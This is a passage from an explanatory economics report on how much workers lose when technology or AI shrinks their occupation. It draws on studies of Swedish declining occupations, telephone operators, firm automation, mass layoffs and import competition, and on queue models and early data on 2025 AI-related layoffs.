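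| Losing occupation-specific skills | Stronger | Other employers no longer need the skills, so workers who would have returned to the occupation have to leave it. The loss is smaller if a growing occupation uses similar skills. |
| Falling to the bottom of the job ladder, with repeated unemployment | Stronger | Searches are likely to take longer, and AI may also threaten the jobs that displaced workers find. The effect would be closer to that of past layoffs for people who enter occupations that AI can't do. |

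## What happened to workers when a whole occupation shrank?

When an occupation shrank over decades, the average person who was in it at the start lost little in earnings. Swedes who worked in such occupations in 1985 earned 2 to 5 percent less over the next 28 years than similar people in other occupations. But people who lost a job in a shrinking occupation did worse than other displaced workers. Both findings can be true because an occupation can shrink without most of its workers losing their jobs, as some retire, some move to other work, and employers hire fewer newcomers.

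### Swedish workers over 28 years

*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) followed 877,324 Swedes who were employed and aged 25 to 36 in 1985. The data run until 2013, when the oldest were 64, so they cover almost all of the group's remaining careers.

The researchers identified declining occupations by comparing two editions of the Occupational Outlook Handbook, a US government careers guide. They called an occupation declining if US employment in it fell by more than 25 percent between 1984 and 2016, and matched the American occupations to Swedish ones. In 1985, 13 percent of Swedish employees worked in occupations that later declined, including typists, telephone operators, seamstresses and machine fitters. For 8 percent of employees, the researchers could link the decline to technology.

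The researchers used American figures to measure occupational decline for two main reasons. First, Sweden's later occupation codes were too coarse to separate typists, whose numbers fell sharply, from secretaries, whose numbers grew. Second, Swedish employment and earnings could influence each other, which would make it hard to tell cause from effect. The American measure predicted the Swedish declines fairly well.

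The regression is simpler than the one used in layoff studies, because it has one observation per person:

Career earningsᵢ = βDᵢ + γXᵢ + δZₖ + εᵢ

Dᵢ equals 1 if person i's 1985 occupation later declined, and 0 otherwise. Xᵢ contains the person's sex, age, education, county and 1985 pay. Zₖ contains traits of occupation k, such as its usual lifetime earnings, its past growth and the growth US forecasters expected in 1986. It also contains the broad occupational group and the worker's industry. β is the difference in career earnings that remains after controlling for Xᵢ and Zₖ.

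Edin and colleagues checked whether these controls made the two groups comparable. Men in declining occupations had scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on the Swedish military's cognitive tests. Among men with the same values for the controls, the difference almost disappeared.

| Outcome for people who started in a declining occupation | Compared with people with similar personal traits | Compared with similar people in similar occupations and industries |
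|---|---|---|
| Number of jobs in the occupation by 2013, relative to other occupations | 33% lower | 20% lower |
| Total earnings, 1986–2013 | 5.0% lower | 1.8% lower |
| Time in work, 1986–2013 | 6 months less | 2 months less |
| Chance of still being in the 1985 occupation in 2013 | 11 points lower | 4.5 points lower |

The right-hand column comes from a closer comparison, but its occupations differ less in how much they shrank. For an occupation expected to lose a third of its jobs, a starting estimate nearer 5 percent than 2 percent is therefore more suitable. Larger declines usually came with larger losses, so even 5 percent could be too low for an occupation that almost disappears.

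The percentages look small partly because careers were long and pay was rising. Over the 28 years, people earned on average almost 39 times their predicted starting annual pay. The loss was 1.1 to 2.1 years of that starting pay, which is a lot of money for one household.

### Why the true loss may be smaller

Edin and colleagues regard 2 to 5 percent as a likely upper bound. Their regression measures the gap between two groups, and the technology that shrank some occupations may have helped people in the others:

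Measured gap = effect on people in declining occupations − effect on people in other occupations

Suppose computers lowered typists' career earnings by 4 percent and raised everyone else's by 1 percent. The measured gap would be 5 percent, although the typists lost only 4. Edin and colleagues think other workers are likely to have gained in this way because Swedish pay rose strongly in these years. They divided workers into 30 groups by age, sex and education, and real wages grew by at least 1.4 percent a year in every group.

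The argument fails if people in other occupations also lost earnings. Former typists might compete for similar office jobs and lower the pay there, making the measured gap too small. To test this, the researchers left out occupational categories that contained both declining and other occupations. The estimated losses rose slightly, to between 3 and 6 percent, so competition from displaced workers seems to have had only a modest effect in Sweden, where most occupations weren't shrinking. If AI lowered pay in most occupations at once, the gap would no longer be an upper bound.

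The researchers also tried two measures based on whether a technology could replace the workers, regardless of how employment changed. The loss was 5 to 7 percent when they judged whether a technology had replaced nearly all of an occupation's tasks. It was 1 to 3 percent, with a wide margin of error, when they used a Google search for reports of such replacement. An earlier version of the study found similar or smaller losses in American survey data, though those estimates were less precise. Sweden's generous retraining and unemployment systems are therefore probably not the only reason the average loss was modest.

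### The lowest-paid workers in each occupation

Career earnings losses were much larger, at 8 to 11 percent, for people whose 1985 pay was in the bottom third of their occupation. These workers also spent 1.2 to 1.4 fewer years employed. The top third lost little or nothing.

A simple theory of job choice predicts the opposite, that the best workers in a shrinking occupation lose the most. Suppose typing declines and typists can become cashiers. The worst typists must also be poor cashiers, since they would otherwise have chosen that job already. The best typists may be average cashiers, so they have more to lose from switching. Edin and colleagues could explain their results only by adding to the theory the time it takes to find a new job. If capable people find work faster in the new occupation, the best typists can leave early and lose little, while the weakest stay until they lose their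 jobs and then search for a long time.

The records partly support this explanation. In declining occupations, people in the bottom third spent about 63 extra days registered as unemployed between 1992 and 2013, about 20 percent more than average. But unemployment and official retraining together accounted for only 22 percent of their lost working time. Edin and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rest was unregistered job search, private training or time out of the labour force.

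In Gulyas and Pytka's study of Austrian mass layoffs, by contrast, the workers whose own skills had earned them the most took the largest wage cuts. Their sample included only people who had already lost their jobs. The Swedish sample also includes people who left before any layoff, and highly paid workers may have been better at doing so.

### Losing a job while the occupation is shrinking

Bana (2019), in *Identifying Vulnerable Displaced Workers*, used the official US displaced worker surveys from 2004 to 2014 to study only people who had lost a job when their plant or company closed or moved.

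No US source gives reliable yearly employment for detailed occupations in each state, so Bana estimated it from the industries that employ them:

Predicted growth of an occupation in a state = Σⱼ wⱼgⱼ

Here wⱼ is industry j's estimated share of the occupation's jobs in that state, and gⱼ is the industry's growth in the rest of the country. Suppose 70 percent of a state's claims handlers work in insurance and 30 percent in hospitals. If insurance employment falls by 6 percent and hospital employment grows by 2 percent, the predicted growth for claims handlers is −3.6 percent.

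A fall of one standard deviation in this growth rate, or about four percentage points, was associated with 16.1 percent more time out of work and 9.2 percent lower weekly pay in the new job. These figures cover only people who had found work by the time of the survey. The pay estimate compares people from related occupations who lost jobs in different conditions. When the comparison wasn't limited to related occupations, the effect on pay was about 6 percent. Slower growth in the occupation also made people more likely to change occupation, but it didn't measurably affect whether they found work.

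When Bana included the growth of a worker's occupation and industry in the same regression, the estimated effect of occupational growth on time out of work was about ten times that of industry growth. The result for pay is less clear because neither effect was statistically significant. The two growth rates tend to move together, so their effects on pay are hard to separate.

Bana's result supports the view that displaced workers recover better when other employers still want their skills. But the estimate can't be scaled up to conclude that a 40-point fall in an occupation would cut displaced workers' pay by 92 percent, because it reflects temporary conditions in the year of the job loss. Average growth over that year and the previous two had no measurable effect on pay. Bana also held each industry's mix of occupations fixed, so her measure counts claims handlers' jobs lost because insurance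 is shrinking, but not those lost because growing insurers replace claims handlers with AI.

The Goldman Sachs study by Mei and Rindels is closer to that case and covers a longer period. For each decade since 1980, they identified the occupations with the steepest declines in employment due to technology. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* that people displaced from these occupations took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and their pay initially fell by over 3 percentage points more. They tended to end up in more routine jobs that required less analysis and less contact with people.

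Over ten years, earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less for displaced workers whose occupation shrank than for people who were never displaced. That gap may exaggerate the loss, because the people who were never displaced turned out to have secure careers. Comparing the workers from shrinking occupations with other displaced workers avoids this problem and gives a gap of 5 points.

Over the decade, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much in earnings as others displaced by technology. The first group changed occupation more readily and more often moved into analytical work. Young graduates in cities also lost least after workplace closures in Sweden. However, AI can now do much of the analytical work that earlier graduates moved into, so this advantage could be smaller for workers displaced by AI.

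Recessions widened the gap between people displaced by technology and other displaced workers. The difference in time out of work grew by about three weeks, and the differences in the risk of becoming unemployed again and of leaving the labour force each grew by 5 percentage points. People who took vocational or technical training within three years of losing their jobs had about 2 percentage points more wage growth over the decade, though some of that gain may reflect who chose to train rather than the training itself.

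### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next two decades AT&T, the dominant US telephone company, replaced most local operators across more than half of the network with machines that let callers dial for themselves. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) compared cities that switched at different times. For example, Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, didn't switch until 1939.

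After a city switched, the number of young women working there as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. Feigenbaum and Gross linked census records ten years apart to find out what happened to the women who already had these jobs. Many women had married and changed their names in between, so the researchers used family trees from a genealogy website to find them. They compared operators with similar working women in the same neighbourhood, in both cities that had switched and cities that had not.

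Telephone operators in cities that switched to automation were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later. This drop was small compared with the fall in jobs because turnover was high. Even without automation, only about a quarter of operators would still have been in the job after ten years. Few of those affected found other jobs in the telephone industry or at private switchboards.

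Operators over 25 were more likely to have made a career of the job and lost more from automation. Ten years later, they were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all, which accounts for more than half of those who lost operator jobs. Among operators of all ages who were still working, automation moved about one in ten into a lower-paid occupation. On average, their new occupations paid about 5 percent less than the ones they would have had without automation. The census did not record individual pay until 1940, so this figure is based on what women in each occupation typically earned that year and would miss a pay cut within an occupation.

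The next generation of young women did much better. Automation removed almost 2 percent of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group employers mostly hired as operators. Yet the share of these women in work hardly changed. More of them took typing and secretarial jobs, which paid about as well, or restaurant jobs, which paid less. Women aged 16 to 20 ended up in occupations that paid about 2 percent less on average, while those aged 21 to 25 saw almost no change.

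Feigenbaum and Gross's best estimate is that employment didn't change, but the margin of error is wide enough that they can't quite rule out a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs. They also found that new work was less likely to make up for the lost jobs in cities that depended on manufacturing, or where the Great Depression had reduced demand.

A forecast based only on the older operators' losses would be too pessimistic about people who have not yet chosen an occupation, but using only the next generation's outcomes would miss the harm to women who had already built careers. In the sum for total losses at the start of this report, the term for people never hired could be close to zero if other employers are expanding, even when displaced workers lose a lot.

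The national change was also slower than the sudden changes in individual cities. According to Feigenbaum and Gross's *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, AT&T took nearly a century to automate the work completely. Call switching was tied to almost every other part of the business, and at first the machines were profitable only in large markets. An operator in 1925 could still move to a city that needed operators, and some did move away. A claims handler might not have this option if every insurer can buy the same AI system in the same year.

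### When a single firm automates

A worker whose employer automates can often do the same job elsewhere. In *What happens to workers at firms that automate*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) linked the records of workers in the Netherlands to their employers' spending on automation between 2000 and 2016, and looked at what happened to existing employees when that spending suddenly jumped.

Over the following five years, the average employee lost a total of 9 percent of one year's earnings, or about 1.8 percent of what someone on steady pay would earn in that time. The loss came mainly from working fewer days, and it was larger for older workers, people with a middle level of education and employees of small firms. Spending on computers caused no such losses, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that every purchase of new technology displaces people.

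This average covers everyone who worked at the firm before it automated, and most of them stayed. BenefitsPRO's *Higher skilled workers more likely to leave when firms automate* (2019) reported from an early draft that 8.5 percent of longer-serving employees had left after five years. That is too low to include normal turnover, so it presumably counts only the extra departures caused by automation. If those people bore the whole loss, each would have lost about one year's pay over five years, or roughly 20 percent a year. This estimate is rough, because some leavers probably gained and some stayers may have lost. But it suggests that even when the average loss is small, some workers could lose about as much as they would after an ordinary layoff.

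*Automatic Reaction*, another early version by Bessen, Goos and colleagues, found that daily wages hardly changed and benefits replaced only part of the lost income. It also found that automation affected workers more gradually than mass layoffs do and displaced far fewer of them. Dutch workers could look for similar jobs at firms that had not automated, so their losses are probably smaller than those from a technology that spreads through a whole occupation.

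### How small and large losses can both be right

These studies average over different people. Some include everyone whose occupation or employer was affected, and others only those who lost a job.

| Study | Who is in the average | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Edin and colleagues | Everyone who started in an occupation that later shrank | 2–5% of earnings over 28 years |
| Bessen and colleagues | Everyone already employed at a firm that automated | 9% of one year's earnings, spread over five years |
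| Feigenbaum and Gross | All operators in cities that automated | About 4 points less likely to be working after ten years; those at work were in occupations that paid about 5% less |
| Bana | People who lost jobs when a plant or company closed or moved | 9.2% lower weekly pay for each four-point fall in the occupation's growth |
| Mei and Rindels, as reported by Lichtenberg | People who lost jobs in occupations that technology was shrinking | Nearly 10 points less earnings growth over ten years |

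Suppose 15 percent of the workers in a shrinking occupation are displaced and each loses 25 percent of their earnings, while the rest lose nothing. The average loss across the occupation is then 0.15 × 25 = 3.75 percent, which is within the Swedish range. A small average loss among exposed workers is therefore consistent with large losses for those who are displaced.

More generally:

Average loss per exposed worker = pL + (1 − p)S

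Here p is the share of exposed workers who are displaced, L is the average loss among displaced workers, and S is the average loss among the other exposed workers. S could be above zero if people who keep their jobs get smaller raises. If the other 85 percent lost 1 percent each, the average loss among all exposed workers would rise from 3.75 to 4.6 percent.

Confusing the average loss among displaced workers with the average loss among all exposed workers can lead to very large errors. Suppose a million exposed workers each earn $50,000 a year, and 15 percent of them are displaced and lose 25 percent of their earnings. The average loss across all million workers is 3.75 percent, for a total of $1.875 billion a year. A forecaster who applied the 25 percent loss to all million workers would get $12.5 billion, while one who applied the 3.75 percent average to only the 150,000 displaced workers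 would get about $281 million.

The average loss also depends on the period measured. Edin and colleagues counted earnings from 1985, before most of the decline had happened. Assuming otherwise steady pay, someone who lost a job in 1995 and then earned 25 percent less until 2013 would have lost only about 16 percent of their earnings over the full 28 years. If 15 percent of workers had this experience and the rest lost nothing, the average loss would be 2.4 percent.

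This arithmetic shows that the findings can be consistent, but not how many Swedes were displaced. Edin and colleagues didn't count layoffs, and the average loss would also be 3.75 percent if 30 percent of workers lost 12.5 percent each. They did find that starting in a declining occupation raised the chance of registering as unemployed at any point between 1992 and 2013 by only 1 to 4 percentage points. That suggests the decline caused relatively few extra spells of unemployment, although some people may have lost a job and found another without registering.

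The two kinds of study also find different losses when they use similar units. With future earnings discounted at 5 percent a year, the Swedish loss per exposed worker is 1.5 to 4.5 percent. Davis and von Wachter used the same discount rate and found that displaced American men lost about 10 to 20 percent of what they would have earned over 20 years. Layoffs generally cost Swedes less, which explains part of the difference.

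### Retirement and people who leave anyway

By 2013, about 70 percent of the Swedes whom Edin and colleagues followed had left their 1985 occupation or were out of work. At a steady rate, that means a little over 4 percent of those remaining left each year. People in declining occupations left faster, and their chance of staying fell almost in proportion to the number of jobs.

Attrition is slower for a whole occupation than for one employer. If 15 percent of an insurer's claims handlers leave each year, many of them probably go to other insurers. The insurer can shrink quickly by not replacing them, but those moves don't change the number of claims handlers in the country. That number falls only when people retire, stop working or change occupation. A forecaster who uses a company's turnover rate for a whole occupation will predict too few layoffs.

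Suppose there are 1,000 claims handlers and employers eventually want only 600. About 40 a year retire or move to other work without losing earnings, and employers hire nobody new. Each displaced worker loses 25 percent of their earnings.

| Time taken to cut 400 jobs | People who leave anyway | People displaced | Average loss per original worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 years | 200 | 200 | 5% |
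| 2 years | 80 | 320 | 8% |
| 1 year | 40 | 360 | 9% |

The same 400 jobs disappear in every row, but the loss to existing workers depends heavily on how fast they disappear. The 15 percent displacement rate in the earlier example corresponds to cutting the jobs over a little more than six years. Even the ten-year case would probably involve some layoffs, because people don't always leave the employers that need to cut staff. Fewer people also change jobs in recessions, and annual losses in Sweden's declining occupations were larger during the recessions of the 1990s and late 2000s.

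Retirement reduces the number of layoffs, but it can still leave workers worse off. Among Swedes who were 37 to 48 in 1985, those in declining occupations had worked four to eight months less by 2013 than similar people in other occupations. Slightly earlier retirement accounted for about half of the difference. People who were 49 to 60 in 1985 lost less, probably because most had reached retirement age before much of the decline happened. If AI shrinks an occupation within a few years, workers in their fifties won't have that protection, because they will still be in the occupation when the jobs disappear, at an age when finding another job is hardest.

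## Do losses grow when many workers are displaced at once?

Displaced workers probably lose more when employers throughout an occupation cut jobs than when one employer does, because fewer firms want their skills and more people compete for the remaining work. Nobody has measured the difference directly. The best evidence comes from large local layoffs, import competition and economic models, and suggests that the speed of job cuts matters as well as their number.

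Studies of a single employer can't show this effect, because other employers are still hiring for the same occupation.

The usual comparison with workers who keep their jobs can also understate the loss. Suppose all insurers automate in the same year. Maria then earns $10,000 a year less than she otherwise would have. Handlers who keep their jobs also earn $2,000 a year less than they otherwise would have, because so many people are willing to replace them. Comparing Maria with those handlers would put her loss at only $8,000 a year.

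Workers laid off in recessions, when many people lose jobs at once, have larger earnings losses than those laid off at other times. But recessions are only a partial test for displacement by AI, because employers mostly start hiring for the same occupations again afterward.

### What raises losses and what lowers them

When many people lose similar jobs, each opening attracts more applicants and searches take longer. A randomised experiment by Crépon and colleagues, which Levy Yeyati cites, found that helping some job seekers could stop others from getting jobs they would otherwise have got. Displaced workers can also lower pay in the occupations they move into. Training courses fill up, local shops lose customers, and nearby firms may lose a major buyer or supplier.

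Other forces reduce the losses. If workers know the cuts are coming, some can retrain or leave early. Retirements and fewer new entrants shrink the occupation without layoffs. Cheaper insurance leaves customers with more to spend on other things, and the firms that sell those things may hire. These forces mostly take years to work, while a queue for jobs can form in months.

### When a very large employer cuts jobs

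*Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs* (Gathmann, Helm and Schönberg, 2017) studies 62 large layoffs in West Germany between 1981 and 2004. In each layoff, a plant that sold its products beyond the local area shed at least 500 workers. The average layoff removed 1.9 percent of the jobs in its district, an area roughly the size of a US county. The paper compares each affected district with one that had a similar mix of industries, ages and skills but no such layoff.

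Four years later, the affected districts had 3.7 percent fewer jobs than the comparison districts, and after ten years they had 6.5 percent fewer. Firms other than the one that made the layoff accounted for about 35 percent of the lost jobs after four years and 55 percent after ten. These firms did not begin to shrink until a year after the layoff, which suggests that the layoff caused their decline, since a general local slump would probably have hit all the firms at the same time.

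Firms in the same broad industry shrank most, by 5 percent in four years. Gathmann and colleagues think this is because similar firms benefit from being near one another, for example by sharing knowledge and a pool of suitable workers. Local services also lost about 0.4 jobs for each job cut in the original layoff.

The people who had worked in these districts did much better than the districts themselves. Four years after the layoff, they were only 0.8 percentage points less likely to be employed than workers in the comparison districts, while the displaced workers among them were almost 40 points less likely to be employed. If displaced workers made up about 1.9 percent of the workforce, they account for nearly all of the 0.8 points (0.019 × 40 = 0.76), and other workers in the district lost very little employment on average.

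Workers under 50 avoided most of the damage by finding jobs in other districts, and fewer people moved in. Workers over 50 rarely moved, and they were 3.4 percentage points less likely to be employed. There was no lasting fall in local wages, either because so many people left or because employers found it hard to cut pay.

This way out depends on other regions still hiring, which they might not be if AI reached every region at once.

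Smaller layoffs may not harm other local firms. Gathmann and colleagues mention two studies that found no such harm from smaller job cuts. One of those projects led to *Effects of mass layoffs on local employment* (vom Berge and Schmillen, 2023), which found that local spillovers significantly reduced the effect of German mass layoffs on local employment. The effect of AI layoffs on a local economy may therefore depend on whether they happen at one dominant employer or across many small ones.

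### Workers exposed to Chinese imports

Import competition affects whole industries, so it is closer to the AI case than a layoff at one firm is. In *Trade Adjustment*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues used Social Security records to follow 508,129 Americans with steady earnings from 1992 to 2007. They measured each worker's exposure by the growth in Chinese imports in the industry where that person worked in 1991. US imports can also rise because of changes inside the United States, so they used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part due to China's own growth.

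They compared a manufacturing worker at the 75th percentile of industry exposure with one at the 25th. Over 16 years, the more exposed worker earned less by 46 percent of one year's starting pay. Manufacturing workers earned about 18 times their starting annual pay over that time, so the loss was about 2.5 percent of total earnings. That is within the range Edin and colleagues found for Swedes in shrinking occupations. Both averages include many people who never lost a job.

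The same difference in exposure had very different effects on different workers:

| Workers | Loss over 16 years, in years of starting pay |
|---|---|
| All | 0.46 |
| Lowest-paid third | 1.22 |
| Middle third | 0.66 |
| Highest-paid third | About 0 |
| Less than five years with their employer | 1.01 |
| Five years or more with their employer | 0.12 |

The tenure result differs from those of most layoff studies, in which long-tenured workers tend to lose more. The difference may arise because seniority protects people from losing their jobs, which affects the results of a study that covers everyone in an exposed industry but not one limited to displaced workers.

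Exposed workers spent almost as many years in work as others, but they earned less in those years. Many moved from one industry facing Chinese competition to another. The correlation between import growth in a worker's 1991 industry and in their 2007 industry was 0.43, and it would have been 0.17 if everyone who left their original employer had gone to an industry without Chinese competition. Low-paid workers mostly stayed in manufacturing, while highly paid workers more often left it and recovered their losses. Unlike the younger Germans, exposed Americans didn't limit their losses much by moving to other areas.

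The true losses may be larger, because this method can't detect a fall in pay that affects everyone with similar skills, including the less exposed workers in the comparison.

### When workers see the change coming

Fear of a new technology can raise pay in the occupation it threatens. Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Obsolescence Rents*, explain this with a model in which people choose an occupation when young and find it hard to leave later. A young person enters if

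(pay now − d) + δ(expected later pay − d) > 0

Here pay is measured relative to what other work pays, d is how much the person dislikes the occupation, in money terms, and δ is the weight they give to the future. Fewer young people enter an occupation if its pay might later collapse. The resulting shortage of workers raises current pay until the higher pay makes up for the risk. Cavounidis and colleagues call the extra pay an obsolescence rent.

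Suppose other jobs pay $50,000 a year, and there is a 50 percent chance that AI will cut claims handlers' pay to $40,000 for the second half of their careers. Ignoring discounting, claims work must pay about $53,300 now to be as attractive as other jobs. If the cut happens, pay falls by about $13,300, but only $10,000 of that is a loss compared with a job that AI never threatened. A forecaster who used pay just before the cut as the baseline would overstate the loss.

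The historical case is teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons. The United States had about 10,000 registered motor trucks in 1910 and just over a million in 1920. During that decade, the number of teamsters fell from about 422,000 to 351,000 while their wages rose. By 1930 about 178,000 were left, and their wages had fallen sharply. Men who were 20 in 1910 were about a third less likely to become teamsters over the next ten years than men who had been 20 in 1900. The oldest workers became more likely to become teamsters, presumably because they expected to retire before trucks took over.

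More recent data show a similar pattern. Occupations that researchers rated in 2013 as likely to be computerised went on to have slower employment growth and faster wage growth than others, and their workforces aged more quickly.

Rising pay in an exposed occupation is therefore weak evidence that its workers are safe. It can mean that young people are avoiding the occupation, which will reduce the number of people displaced later. But existing workers stop benefiting from this higher pay when the technology arrives. In the model, pay is lowest right after that, because many workers are stuck in the occupation, and it recovers partly because fewer people enter. Teamsters had about a decade of warning, but if AI becomes able to do a job within a year or two, few people will have had time to avoid that occupation.

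### A model of the queue for new work

In Levy Yeyati's model, both the slow and the fast path to automation follow an S-shaped adoption curve:

da/dt = κa(1 − a)

Here a is the share of the eventual automation that has already happened, and κ is the speed. AI eventually does 35 percent of all work, and a tenth of that change has happened at the start. The other nine-tenths displaces 31.5 percent of the workforce, however fast it comes. At any time, the share of the workforce displaced per year is

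Displacement = 0.35 × κa(1 − a)

This peaks at 2.6 percent of the workforce a year on the slow path, where κ is 0.3, and at 8.75 percent on the fast path, where κ is 1. In a workforce of 100 million, those peaks are 2.6 million and 8.75 million people a year.

Displaced workers then join a queue for retraining and new jobs. The number who get through per year is

M = Z × (1 − e^(−1.26U/Z))

U is the number of people in the queue, and Z is adjustment capacity. When there is almost no queue, workers need about nine and a half months on average. As the queue grows, the number who get through approaches Z and can't go higher. With a workforce of 100 million and Levy Yeyati's main value for Z, the formula gives these results, ignoring people who give up:

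| People in the queue | Number who get through per year | Average wait if the queue stays this long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | 1.0 year |
| 5 million | 2.4 million | 2.1 years |
| 10 million | 2.6 million | 3.8 years |

People in the queue sometimes get a chance to leave the labour force, for example through disability benefits or early retirement. They leave if they prefer that to waiting. Waiting is less attractive when the queue is longer or when the jobs people are waiting for pay less. Under the model's assumptions, pay in those jobs falls as more people enter them, and it would end up about 23 percent lower if every displaced worker got one.

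The share of displaced workers who leave for good rises from 8 percent when adoption takes 14.6 years to 26 percent when it takes 4.4 years, because queues are longer and pay is lower. If capacity were half as large, the shares would be 24 and 45 percent.

Each displacement also delays everyone else in the queue. At the peak of the slow path, a displacement costs the displaced worker 1.22 years of average earnings and costs others 1.29 years. With twice the capacity, these figures fall to 0.76 and 0.31. A displacement five years after the peak costs others only 0.46 years, partly because the queue has changed and partly because the model discounts later losses more.

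A forecaster shouldn't use 1.22 years as an estimate of lost earnings. Levy Yeyati discounts it to the start of the transition, about seven years before the peak. Discounted to the date of displacement instead, the two costs would be about 1.6 and 1.7 years. The calculation also treats time outside the labour force as worth 58 percent of the earnings a person gives up, and it leaves out the value of skills useful only in the old job or industry, which can be a large part of the loss that layoff studies measure.

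Several of the most important inputs are assumptions:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work eventually automated | 35% | Assumed |
| Adjustment capacity | 2.6% of the workforce per year | Assumed, and set equal to peak displacement on the slow path |
| How the queue slows people down | The formula for M | Assumed |
| How far pay falls in the jobs people move into | 1% more workers lowers pay by about 0.7% | Assumed |
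| Time needed when there is no queue | About nine and a half months | Records from a US training programme |
| Share leaving for good on the slow path | 8% | January 2024 survey of displaced workers |
| How strongly prospects affect the decision to leave | Ten more weeks of benefits cut monthly exits by 0.5 points | Studies of unemployment benefits, plus an assumption that a quarter of the effect is lasting |
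| Value of time not working | 58% of lost earnings | An experiment with job applicants |

The survey figure of 8 percent is also uncertain because it counts people who were out of the labour force on the survey date, some of whom may have returned later.

The conclusion that a faster transition causes more people to give up is much more reliable than the 26 percent figure. The model may overstate the problem, because in it automation doesn't directly increase demand for workers elsewhere in the economy. It may also understate workers' total losses, because it doesn't count lower pay for people already in the jobs that displaced workers enter.

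The model also describes displacement across the whole economy, so it shouldn't be applied to one small occupation. For example, the 229,000 insurance claims and policy processing clerks in the US are less than 0.2 percent of the workforce. If they all lost their jobs in one year, they would use only a small part of the assumed national capacity, although they could still overwhelm local courses and related jobs. The 6.1 million workers whom Manning and colleagues identified as highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt would use more than a year and a half of that capacity.

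### Job losses can come before new jobs

New work may eventually replace the jobs that AI removes, but it can arrive too late for the people who lost them. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) looks for this delay in US data from the spread of computers. Both authors are affiliated with the company micro1.

From 1982 to 1998, newly founded firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost a net 0.96 million. New firms always account for many new jobs, so these totals alone don't show that computers caused either change. Esposito and Zhang therefore compared 84 industries by the number of patents related to automating their workers' occupations.

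By 1982, firms that existed before 1977 had lost more jobs in industries more exposed to automation. The extra loss was about 5 percent of an industry's 1978 employment for each standard deviation of exposure, and newer firms had offset less than 1 percentage point of it. By 1998, the estimated loss at older firms was 9.4 points and the estimated gain at newer firms was 5.9 points. The early loss is estimated fairly precisely, but the margins of error for 1998 are so wide that both true effects could be zero, so the evidence for early job losses is stronger than the evidence for a later recovery.

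Esposito and Zhang also built a model in which firms need time to expand after AI lowers their costs. If the cost reduction happens at once, paid hours immediately fall by 4.6 percent. If the reduction is spread over seven years, paid hours fall by only about 0.25 percent and recover after about seven years.

This result looks much less worrying than Levy Yeyati's, but the two models measure different things. Esposito and Zhang track total hours in the economy, which can recover even if the displaced workers never return. A new firm that hires a 25-year-old in year seven replaces the hours of a 58-year-old who lost a job in year one, but it doesn't restore the older worker's earnings. In both models, faster displacement does much more damage.

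### One employer or a whole occupation?

The starting estimate for long-tenured workers is that they lose 10 to 20 percent of their earnings in the tenth year after an ordinary mass layoff. If the whole occupation is shrinking but other occupations are hiring, a loss of 15 to 25 percent seems more likely. The extra 5 points match Mei and Rindels' estimate of the added loss when technology is shrinking the occupation.

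If many occupations shrink within a few years, the average earnings loss could be 25 to 40 percent. Most of the increase would come from people who never return to work. If 8 percent of displaced workers never return and the rest earn 10 percent less, the average loss is about 17 percent (0.08 × 100 + 0.92 × 10). If 26 percent never return, it is about 33 percent, as much as displaced workers in Spain lost in the fifth year after displacement.

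The average for exposed workers depends more on how many of them lose their jobs. The table assumes that employers eventually cut 40 percent of the jobs. All the ranges are judgements, and the last row is the least certain.

| What happens | Loss per displaced worker after ten years | Average loss per exposed worker |
|---|---|---|
| One employer cuts the jobs within a few months | 10–20% | 4–8% at that employer, close to zero across the occupation |
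| One occupation shrinks over several decades | 15–25% | 2–5% |
| One occupation shrinks within about three years | 15–25% | 4–8% |
| Many occupations shrink within about three years | 25–40% | 10–15% or more |

In the third row, about 12 percent of workers leave anyway during the three years, so 28 percent are displaced. In the last row, fewer people can move to other work before they are laid off, and those who keep their jobs may also have to accept lower pay.

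A forecaster should therefore add about 5 percentage points to the ordinary loss when AI affects one occupation. The much larger losses in the last row apply only if AI displaces several percent of the whole workforce each year, or if displaced workers depend on a local job market or a small group of related occupations that is shrinking just as fast.

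## What has happened so far to people laid off from jobs exposed to AI?

People who lost AI-exposed jobs in 2025 took about a month longer to find new work than other displaced workers. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. These first results cover too short a time to show whether these workers' earnings will stay low. Layoffs that employers blame on AI are still a small share of all US job losses. The clearest change so far is that employers have hired fewer young people for exposed jobs.

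### The first year after the layoff

Mei, one of the two Goldman Sachs economists who studied workers displaced by earlier technologies, used the official displaced worker surveys to study more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). Mei called the effects for AI-exposed jobs "comparable in magnitude" to those in earlier waves of technological change. This gives some support for using the historical estimates as a starting point for AI, at least for the first year.

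Workers aged 35 and over who lost AI-exposed jobs took about five weeks longer to return to full-time work than other displaced workers, and those under 35 took about three weeks longer. The younger workers also held fewer temporary jobs before returning to full-time work, and fewer of them had a second job alongside the new one. Lichtenberg describes the older workers' new jobs as also exposed to AI. If that is typical, some of these workers may be laid off again. Repeated layoffs cause much of the long-run earnings loss in earlier studies.

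The delay costs little compared with a typical lasting loss. Five more weeks without work would cost Maria about $4,800, while her present-value loss over twenty years was about $92,500. Most of that loss comes from lower pay in later years, which nobody can yet measure for people displaced in 2025.

Even the first-year results are uncertain. The survey took place in January 2026, so someone who lost a job in July 2025 could report on only the six months since. The one-year figure must depend on people who lost their jobs around the start of 2025, or on a projection from shorter spells of unemployment.

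The group is also small. If the 15,000 job losses were spread evenly over ten years, about 1,500 happened in 2025. If a quarter of those were from exposed jobs, the estimate would be based on fewer than 400 people. A 10-point gap would then have a margin of error of about 5 points either way. The margin would be wider for separate age groups, so the difference between three weeks and five could easily be due to chance.

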